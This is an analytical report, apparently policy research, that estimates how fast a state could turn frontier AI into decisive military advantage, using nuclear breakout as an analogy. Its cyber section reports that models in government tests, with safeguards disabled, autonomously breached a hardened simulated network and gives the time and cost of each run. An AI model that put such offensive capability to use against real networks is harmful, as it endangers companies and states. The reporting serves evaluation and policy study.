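An industrial lead is the easiest of these thresholds to measure, because an analyst can count drones, interceptors and the factories that make them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on work by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that AI will quickly produce military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, so slow progress in robotics would delay any decisive lead.

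Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove that limit. He thinks automated factories could push economic growth into the tens of per cent a year and produce billions of drones. If the leader's economy grew by 30 per cent a year for a decade while an equally large rival's did not grow at all, the leader's would end up nearly 14 times larger. Winter-Levy says the United States already has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and still can't force Russia to give way on matters Russia cares about enough. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output and have little more success coercing it.

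A lead in drones could still be decisive against a state without nuclear weapons, although the United States failed to win in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite its wealth and technology. Against a nuclear state, such a lead would matter mainly if the factories also produced the sensors and interceptors needed for a disarming strike.

Factory production would also give rivals warning, because they would see sensor networks spreading across the oceans or missile defences going up and would have time to respond. Winter-Levy thinks a breakthrough in analysing intelligence that a state already collects would be much harder to see. The easiest threshold to measure is therefore also the most likely to give useful warning.

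### Whether rivals could adapt in time

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast other nuclear states adapt. If AI progress is faster, a rival's weapons could be temporarily vulnerable. Soviet submarines are a precedent. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy tracked them better than most people realised, partly because they had to pass through narrow straits, though never well enough to destroy them all at once.

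*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes the opposing case that nuclear states have been safe only because weapons technology advanced slowly enough for them to protect their forces. The United States would have been tempted to strike if it had fielded long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) give a reason to take this argument seriously, noting that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade.

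But the leader has to adapt too. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of his work with Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes inventing an AI method from building products with it and from the slow spread of those products. O'Reilly quotes one of his examples: before OpenAI changed its product in 2025, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users used its reasoning models on a given day. Narayanan does not expect self-improving AI to be an exception. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on its speed.

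Consumer habits are weak evidence here, because a weapons laboratory can benefit from AI without millions of people changing how they work. To carry out a disarming strike, however, armed forces would have to test the systems, change their doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps in secret. Slow adoption is therefore a better argument against a sudden first strike than against a sudden advance in weapon design.

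Rivals may react before any of this is settled. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quicker to attack in a crisis. Estimates of when AI could disarm a rival therefore have to be separate from estimates of when the rival might believe this is possible.

### Gradual, abrupt and spiky gains

In their paper for OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues describe three ways AI capability might respond to more resources, such as computing power. It could improve gradually. It could jump abruptly, so that a small lead in reaching some level gives a decisive advantage. Or it could be "spiky", with extraordinary ability in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity.

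If gains are gradual, no particular model marks the moment when a state becomes dominant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. They doubt that any single level would give decisive power over a rival one level behind, but a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15. The end point is then a gap between two states, and the time to reach it is

time = (gap needed − current gap) / (leader's speed − follower's speed)

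Suppose the leader needs to be 15 levels ahead and is now three ahead. If it gains ten levels a year and the follower gains eight, the leader needs six years. If the leader speeds up to 20 levels a year and the follower still gains eight, it needs one year. If the follower matches the leader's pace, the lead stays at three levels, and if the follower steals the leader's best model, the lead falls to zero.

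Iran needs the same 25 kg of enriched uranium for a bomb however much other countries enrich. When AI improves gradually, an analyst can describe the current military balance and how fast it is changing, but has no fixed threshold to count towards.

If AI gains are abrupt, a breakout time does exist. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a possible "phase change", after which the leading state could turn its advantage into a lasting one. But it is hard to know in advance where the jump lies. Without knowing that, analysts can't calculate the breakout time, though they can work out how soon a state would reach each of several possible thresholds.

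Spiky gains allow the closest equivalent to a nuclear estimate, because an analyst can name one capability and one target, such as tracking a particular country's submarines, though the estimate would apply only to that capability. So far, AI gains have been less spiky. Pruet and colleagues observe that big improvements in mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks have tended to arrive together. If that continues, the state that first reaches one important threshold will probably reach others first too.

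Gradual improvement in AI can also have abrupt military effects. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a trap in one side's supply movements that becomes visible only eight moves ahead. An opponent who can plan seven moves ahead will walk into it, but planning one move further is enough to avoid it. In the table for a disarming strike, raising reliability against each target from 99 to 99.9 per cent similarly turns a likely failure into a likely success.

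For breakout time, it therefore matters whether the military effect jumps or grows gradually, and an AI model's test scores may not reveal this. An analyst who expects a jump should name the capability and the rival it would work against, then estimate the resources needed to reach that capability. If no jump seems likely, it is better to estimate the size of the lead and how fast it is changing, without giving a countdown.

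## Measuring computing power as if it were enriched uranium

After naming an AI threshold, an analyst must measure how far a rival is from it. Analysts estimated Iran's breakout time by counting centrifuges and enriched uranium. For AI, the closest equivalents are chips, training runs and trained models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how governments could regulate AI by controlling chips, likens a chip processing data to a centrifuge enriching uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. It also warns that the analogy is imperfect.

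| Uranium | AI | What matches | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | Chips | Both are physical, scarce and rated by output | The same chips serve civilian customers |
| Separative work (SWU) | Operations used in training | Both add up across machines and months | The operations needed for a given capability keep falling |
| Enriched uranium | A trained model | Both store work already done | People can copy a model, and a better one speeds up work on the next |
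| Centrifuge suppliers | Chip factories | Both have few makers | Chipmaking is even more concentrated |

### Chips are easier to count than software

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters are easy to detect, sellers can refuse to supply chips, buyers and inspectors can measure a chip's output, and few companies make chips. Chip production is more concentrated than the production of nuclear goods. Each item on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between six and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making chips depend on a single company. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

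Iran learned to build its own centrifuges, and outsiders largely lost track of how many it had after 2021. A state without ASML's machines would find it much harder to build its own advanced chips, so its future supply is easier to estimate than Iran's supply of centrifuges. The chips it already has are harder to find, because they emit no radiation for border detectors to pick up and because companies had sold millions before anyone proposed a register.

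AI chips, like centrifuges, are rated by how much work they can do in a given time. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one H100 about 3,200 years at full speed. Real runs are slower because chips wait for data from each other, much as Iran's IR-2m centrifuges fell short of their rating when many ran together. If the chips reach 40 per cent of their rated speed, finishing the run in three months takes about 32,000 of them. Pruet and colleagues estimated that the United States has five million AI chips, so the run would use about 0.6 per cent of them, assuming the average chip matches an H100.

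A training run of 10²⁵ operations would need only about 3,200 chips for three months. Smaller runs are easier for a rival to hide, and developers have been getting the same capability from less computation.

### The work needed keeps falling

Turning natural uranium into one bomb's worth of weapons-grade material takes 5,400 SWU, and that figure does not change from year to year. Better chips, like better centrifuges, do the same work faster, and counting in H100-equivalents accounts for that. But AI developers also find methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations. Uranium enrichment has no equivalent, and counting chips does not measure these improvements.

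The trend is more than a decade old. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the operations needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image-recognition model, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. At its historical rate, Moore's law would have given an 11-fold hardware gain over the same period, and the two gains multiply.

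Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a much faster fall for recent models. They combined results from 38 tests and 179 models into a single capability score, C, and related it to the operations used in training, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much the score rises with more computing, and b measures the quality of the methods. To separate the two, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation use the same methods but differ in size, so differences in their scores show the effect of computing alone. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the operations needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of

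e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k, and each generation of Llama has only four models. Llama 2 implies a fourfold fall each year and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues put the full range at a factor of one to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was ninefold.

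The same figures show how much computing contributed. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 points a year, and that better methods alone would have added about 0.3 a year. A tenfold increase in training operations adds about 0.39 points, or eight to nine months of progress at the 0.55-point rate.

More recently, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities, although computing power is still perhaps the most important resource. He said most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the number.

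His colleague Sam McCandlish argued that rules applying only above 10²⁶ operations may miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has therefore proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. If the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 15 months of better methods. McCandlish also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, the same number of operations would produce a weaker model elsewhere, and an analyst cannot apply Anthropic's figures directly to a rival.

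Anthropic's disclosure worried people who want treaties based on monitoring large clusters of chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, backslashN (2026) pointed out that one such plan would publish all new training methods, assuming that every cluster big enough to use them was monitored. If smaller clusters are enough, publishing them would help secret projects.

The commenter Vladimir Nesov replied that even if this is true of "most" models, the strongest ones could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that one of them, Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶, and that newer methods might now reach the same level with a third as much. By his guess, a hidden run of that kind would still need tens of thousands of chips. He also noted that the unit is ambiguous, because Nvidia's newest chips do 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, so two runs with the same number of operations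 can take very different amounts of chip time.

### A 12-month dash, one year later

Suppose a state would need 12 months to train a model that crosses a dangerous threshold, using all its chips. A year later it has the same chips but knows the latest methods. If those methods need one-sixth as many operations, training now takes two months, and the state has broken no limit on hardware. The table shows how much this result depends on the estimated reduction in operations.

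| Estimate from Ho and colleagues | Yearly fall in operations needed | Length of the dash a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | None | 12 months |
| From Llama 2 | 4-fold | 3 months |
| Central | 6-fold | 2 months |
| Central, following the best methods | 9-fold | 6 weeks |
| From Llama 3.1 | 20-fold | 18 days |
| Highest | 50-fold | 1 week |

Improving methods can also make it worth waiting to start training. If the computing needed for a training run falls sixfold each year, a state might need 12 months for a run that starts now and keeps to today's methods. If it waited four months and used the methods available then, the run would take 6.6 months and finish 10.6 months from now. If it started now and could adopt each improvement during the run without losing progress, it would finish in about seven months. A rival that has not started training may therefore still be getting closer to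 the threshold, unlike a state with idle centrifuges and no new machines or uranium.

Having to learn the new methods, which companies guard, would slow the state down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) left out most of the evidence that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found most useful, because Anthropic had removed it to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A state that had to rediscover the methods would need people, time and chips for experiments, and it could not use those chips for the dash at the same time.

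Some methods also help little unless a developer has more computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which splitting a model into specialised parts saves 10 per cent on a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Estimates based on a period when companies were rapidly buying chips would then overstate how much a state with a fixed number of chips could gain from better methods.

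*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that splits a past 6,930-fold efficiency gain into a 2,700-fold gain that depended on larger scale and a gain of only about 2.6-fold that did not. Davidson thinks the effect is much smaller over a single year. In another invented example, a company's 2026 methods seem 3.3 times as efficient as those of 2025 when it trains a bigger model, but 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 scale. The 12-month dash would then take about five months a year later instead of three and a half.

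Matching an existing capability is also easier than reaching a new one. Ho and colleagues measured how much the computing power needed to match known models has fallen, so their estimate applies better to a state following a leader across a threshold than to one trying to cross it first.

### When better models speed up the next ones

A stock of enriched uranium shortens a dash to a bomb because less work remains, but it does not make the centrifuges run faster. A better AI model can also speed up the remaining work, since its developer can use it to write code, run experiments and search for better training methods.

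Recent models can do much longer pieces of such work. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. On METR's mostly software tasks, it was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with four to seven months in earlier estimates. At the new rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year.

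Time horizons measure what models can do, not how much faster research is going. Pretraining loss is another indicator of progress. It measures how badly a model predicts text during pretraining, the stage in which it learns to do this, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published a related measure, log-perplexity, for 13 of its models, tested on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

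The faster fall also has a less alarming explanation. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the sudden improvement came from a backlog of research that OpenAI can apply only once. Loss is also an incomplete measure because, as Kaplan points out, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

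Two broader capability indices show no such break. METR's researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)). Inspectors can get the same measurement of a uranium sample's enrichment from any competent laboratory, but a model's score depends on which test they choose and how long they let the model work.

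The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the difference. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that Anthropic's training compute was not growing any faster during this period. That counts against the view that extra research effort achieves little without extra chips, though he still thinks a shortage of chips could limit the speed-up later.

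Outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence, and the public data can be interpreted another way. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread opened in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's speedup might be the same one OpenAI had already had. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on three of four capability measures had accelerated since 2023, and that the faster trend among reasoning models best explained this.

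Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company credited its latest strong result to more computing power and investment. In late November, however, its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An analyst should not assume that every developer is accelerating as Anthropic appears to be.

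If progress speeds up, estimates based on the old pace will be too long. A dash expected to take 12 months would take about nine at 1.3 times the old pace, six at twice and four at three times. The length of a long dash also depends on whether faster progress leads to further speed-ups.

Tadepalli modelled this for a developer with a fixed number of chips and researchers. Models must become able to do more of the research tasks, or people become the bottleneck. They must also do each task with less computing, or the developer has fewer and fewer chips for each task. Progress accelerates by itself only if each doubling of total research effort produces more than one doubling in both the range of tasks and efficiency. Tadepalli estimated 3.45 doublings for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. In simulations that varied the uncertain numbers, progress accelerated by itself in 49 per cent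 of cases.

The rate at which computing requirements fall was by far the biggest source of uncertainty in that result. Self-acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains, but in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. The same poorly known rate determines whether a 12-month dash shrinks to three months or one week. The model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so it may overstate how easily a dash would accelerate itself.

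### The stock can jump overnight

A state that copies a model's weights skips months of training. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel, because knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to produce one. Training, the equivalent of enrichment, is already done when the weights are copied, and someone with moderate skill can use the model.

A state that steals a model still needs chips to run it, though far fewer than it took to train. Analysts can therefore use a count of the state's chips to estimate how many copies it could run after the theft, but they can no longer use it to estimate how long the state would take to get the model. A state with chips for 1,000 copies could do less with the same model than an original owner able to run 100,000.

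Distillation is a slower way to gain from someone else's work. A developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which it may be able to get as an ordinary customer. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason China has narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026). If Washington is right, an estimate based on China's own chips and researchers would have understated how fast it was progressing.

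The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, and a reasonable working figure for late 2026 is that they trail the leading American models by six to eight months. If the gap is seven months and the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, the Chinese models can handle tasks about a quarter as long. But if the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a follower that learned today's methods could match the leader's model of seven months ago with about a third of the operations the leader used.

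Comparisons of released models can understate a lead, much as a breakout estimate based on declared plants misses hidden ones. Kaplan's data include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so an analyst who knows only the released models cannot tell whether the true gap is wider or narrower than the public one.

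### The same chips serve customers

The enrichment cap in the 2015 agreement with Iran has no simple equivalent for chips, because the same chips can do civilian and military work. Sastry and colleagues point out that a highly capable model also has a wider range of uses than enriched uranium.

A state can therefore shorten its dash by taking chips away from customers. If a company uses 30 per cent of its chips for research and training and 70 per cent for customers, moving half the customers' share would raise the research and training share to 65 per cent, and a 12-month dash would take about five and a half months. How fast the state could do this depends on its Compute Mobilization Latency and on how closely its data centres are connected, because a large training run needs chips that can exchange data quickly.

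Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power and what share of AI research AI itself performs. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check the figures. This would give analysts something like the IAEA's regular reports on Iran's plants, but only for companies that cooperate. A government preparing a dash would have good reason to stop its companies from publishing.

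### What to count, and how wrong the count could be

An analyst should still start with chips because outsiders can count them more accurately than any other input. The analyst must also estimate the other inputs, though those estimates have much larger errors.

| Input | What to count | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Usable hardware | H100-equivalents in known data centres, at realistic speed | Perhaps 1.5 times either way; unknown for hidden chips |
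| Operations needed | The training run of the latest model near the threshold | Up to 2.7 times too high after three months; up to 50 times after a year |
| Pace of research | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate | 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate at one leading company; unclear elsewhere |
| Chips taken from customers | How companies divide their computing power | Large, because few companies publish it |
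| Best model available | Released, unreleased and stolen models | Too abrupt to average |

The hardware error is a judgement, based on the difference between chips that run at a third of their rated speed and chips that run at half. The errors for operations come from the range that Ho and colleagues found. If requirements fall 50-fold a year, they fall 2.7-fold in three months, so a recent estimate is far more reliable than an old one.

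Suppose an analyst estimates that a rival's dash would take 12 months, based on a model from three months ago. Better methods since then could have cut this to four and a half months, and error in the hardware estimate widens the range to between three and 18 months. If the model is a year old, the range becomes five days to 18 months, too wide to be of much use for planning. The IAEA reported on Iran's uranium stock every quarter, and an AI estimate would need revising at least as often, with new figures for methods as well as hardware.

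The analyst should estimate theft separately from that range and judge how likely it is. If the rival copies a model that has already crossed the threshold, the time to reach it is zero, however few chips the rival has, and averaging zero with 12 months would describe neither case.

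## How long it takes to turn a model into military force

A rival that trains or steals a model above a dangerous threshold still has to put it to military use. Fielding time is the time between obtaining a capable model and putting into use a military capability that depends on it. It is the AI counterpart of weaponization, which analysts thought would take Iran from several months to about two years. Fielding time varies far more, from hours for some cyber attacks to more than a decade for a new class of submarine, so analysts need a separate estimate for each kind of force.

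### Seven steps that partly overlap

Suppose an army wants a new drone whose software comes from a frontier model. The table breaks the work into seven steps, with invented durations.

| Step | What happens | Waits for | Months | Finished by month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The army gets the right and the means to run the model | – | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptation | Engineers fit the model to military data and tasks | Access | 3 | 4 |
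| Testing | Evaluators find out how often it fails | Adaptation | 2 | 6 |
| Integration | Engineers connect it to sensors, weapons and command networks | Testing | 4 | 10 |
| Production | Factories build the drones | Adaptation | 12 | 16 |
| Doctrine | Commanders decide how to use them | Testing | 6 | 12 |
| Training | Units practise with the finished system | Integration and production | 3 | 19 |

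The durations add up to 31 months, but the drones are ready after 19 because some steps overlap. Fielding time is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before it. Here the critical path is access, adaptation, production and training.

Speeding up any other step saves no time. If the army wrote its doctrine in three months instead of six, it would still wait 19 months for its drones. Halving production time would bring the total down to 13 months, but halving it again would not help, because testing and integration would then hold up training. News that a rival has doubled its factory output therefore matters only if production was the constraint.

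A state can also complete some steps before it has the model, much as Wohlstetter expected a state building a bomb to have everything else ready by the time it had enough fissile material. If the army has already built the drones, connected them to its networks and written the doctrine, only access, adaptation, testing and training remain, which take nine months in this example. Fielding time therefore depends heavily on what the rival has already prepared.

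### Cyber operations

Cyber attack takes the fewest steps, because a state that can run the model needs no factory. The best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the American security firm SpecterOps. The network represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Its Windows computers belong to three separately administered groups, and its defences include software that watches each machine for attacks. AISI planted a weak path in its earlier simulations but not in this one. Each model started with a connection to the network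 and no password. AISI's only instruction was to obtain the scrambled form of the research group's administrator password, which would give the model control of that group's computers.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

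Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI found that the models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its earlier simulated networks. During the attack, the model did part of the work that engineers would do during adaptation in most military projects.

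AI models have quickly become better at attacking computer networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's previous test, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. In May AISI said it could not tell how such models would perform against defended company systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By December two models had beaten a much better protected network in every run they finished.

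Some conditions made the attack easier than a real one. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to its alarms. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards, but this matters less when the attacker is a state, which could do the same if it held the weights. Zorz notes, however, that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human operator could improve the models' results.

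Testers disagree about how far the skill extends. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, its label for models that can either attack hardened targets in new ways when given only a high-level goal, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help (OpenAI). AISI said its results supported the rating. The security firm Irregular thought GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risks to real systems, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra also solved only 52 per cent of the evasion tasks, almost the same share as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That weakness would matter most against a military network that staff are monitoring.

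Attacking a particular rival's command network would take much longer than 15 hours, because the attackers would first need lasting access to it and a replica to rehearse on. AISI needed five months to build a small network of its own design, so copying a secret one would probably take longer unless spies already had the plans. A reasonable guess is three months if a cyber unit has already done much of this work, and 18 months if it has done little. A better model shortens the attack but does little to speed up the spying.

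At $168 each, attacks on 1,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000. A state could therefore disrupt a rival's companies on a large scale soon after getting the model, even if it still couldn't break into the rival's nuclear command network.

### Intelligence and targeting

The American military already uses frontier models. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to press reports in February 2026, American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but the reports did not describe its role. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) cites a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, as saying that the department historically used too little AI, and describes plans to put xAI's Grok on both classified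 and unclassified networks.

Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on the government's top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). In the Department of War's AI strategy, a memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to agree a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a main criterion for buying models.

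The difference matters because models improve quickly. If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR measured, an 18-month-old model handles tasks 1/32 as long as a new model does, while a month-old model handles tasks about four-fifths as long. A military that used a model with downloadable weights could do better than one that waited 18 months to use the best model. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that models with downloadable weights trail the leading models by about seven months on AISI's 32-step network attack.

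Hegseth's 30-day target is for what suppliers should make possible. It does not require every unit to have the newest model within a month, and it covers only the access step. Other parts of the memo deal with later steps. Hegseth ordered first demonstrations of seven AI projects within six months, including one on AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He created a board that meets monthly and can waive rules not set by law. He also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days, which could slow access if a company refuses them. The strategy is the Pentagon's third in about four years, and Forecast International could not tell how much the new projects would differ in practice from earlier ones.

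Generous and colleagues at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory wrote in November 2025 that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for many of its most important defence needs. They blamed slow procurement and a lack of suitable computing infrastructure. They also thought China's AI companies were already tightly integrated with its army. They were arguing for closer partnerships with AI companies, which gave them a reason to stress the gap.

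Preparing a model to choose targets takes longer than preparing it to summarise intelligence because targeting mistakes kill people or waste weapons, so commanders need to know how often the model is wrong. If evaluators check n independent cases and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a model errs less than once in 100 cases takes about 300 cases without an error, and showing that it errs less than once in 1,000 takes about 3,000. If analysts can establish the truth in 20 cases a day, the first test takes 15 days and the second takes 150. Each new model would need to be tested again.

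A government can skip testing and certification. Hegseth listed both among the "blockers" to eliminate, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning that a model may not do exactly what its users intend. A state willing to accept more errors can field a targeting system sooner, just as a state willing to use a heavy, crude bomb can skip the last stage of enrichment. For a model already running on classified networks, a rough guess is that commanders would rely on it for targeting after six months to two years. The low end matches Hegseth's deadline for first demonstrations, and the high end allows time for careful tests and for staff to change how they work.

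### Autonomous weapons at scale

A drone force requires manufacturing as well as software. In November 2025, US Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said that the army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and aimed to buy a million within two to three years. He estimated that Ukraine and Russia were each making about 4 million a year, and that China could probably make more than twice that. The time each country would need to get a million drones at these rates is something like a breakout time.

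| Source of the drones | Drones a year | Time to reach one million |
|---|---|---|
| US Army purchases in 2025 | 50,000 | 20 years |
| US Army goal | 330,000–500,000 | 2–3 years |
| Ukraine or Russia | About 4 million | 3 months |
| China, if its factories switched to military drones | More than 8 million | Under 7 weeks |

These figures are a year old. They are also not strictly comparable, because the first is what one army bought and the last is what a country's factories could make. Most of the drones are small and short-ranged, and people fly many of them by remote control. A million of them could matter a great deal in a land war, but they could not cross an ocean or find a submarine.

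A frontier model is too large to run on a small drone, so engineers would use it to write the drone's software or to train a smaller model. A state that already has millions of drones could then upgrade them without building new ones. A reasonable guess is that this would take three to 12 months, depending on how much testing the state does and whether the drones' computers are powerful enough. Drone factories are therefore a kind of latency, and an analyst should count them before any rival has a dangerous model.

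The United States is reorganising its forces as well as buying drones. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone efforts. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to reach initial operational capability, meaning that it can start working (Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The officials in charge have until 31 December 2026 to discuss new buying powers with Congress and until 7 January to nominate a commander. Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker (2026), *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

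A new unified command needs authority from Congress. If Congress does not act, the memo allows Hegseth to delegate powers he already has, which might get the command started without giving it everything he wants. The plan allows a year to set up a headquarters, career paths and buying rules, while the army allowed two to three years to buy the drones. On those schedules the command would be ready first, but if Congress delays it, the drones could arrive before anyone has settled how to use them together.

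### Sensors, interceptors and submarines

Threatening a rival's nuclear submarines and missiles would require new satellites, undersea sensors, interceptors and perhaps new ships. This hardware takes the longest to build. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 2026 that the average time for a major American defence programme to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years. That average is partly based on forecasts because many of the programmes are unfinished, and GAO considers their schedules too optimistic.

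The Pentagon has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, which aims to finish prototypes and first deliveries within five years. But nearly half of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology, according to ExecutiveGov. A model that designed a better interceptor might help such programmes by solving technical problems early, or it might lead the Pentagon to start even more programmes before their technology is ready.

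The Columbia class, the next generation of American missile submarines, shows how slowly major weapons are built. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first boat formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Pruet and colleagues use the same submarines to show what could happen if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate. Before the last of the 12 planned boats first went to sea, sensing science would be 50 years beyond where planners might have expected it to be when the boats retired.

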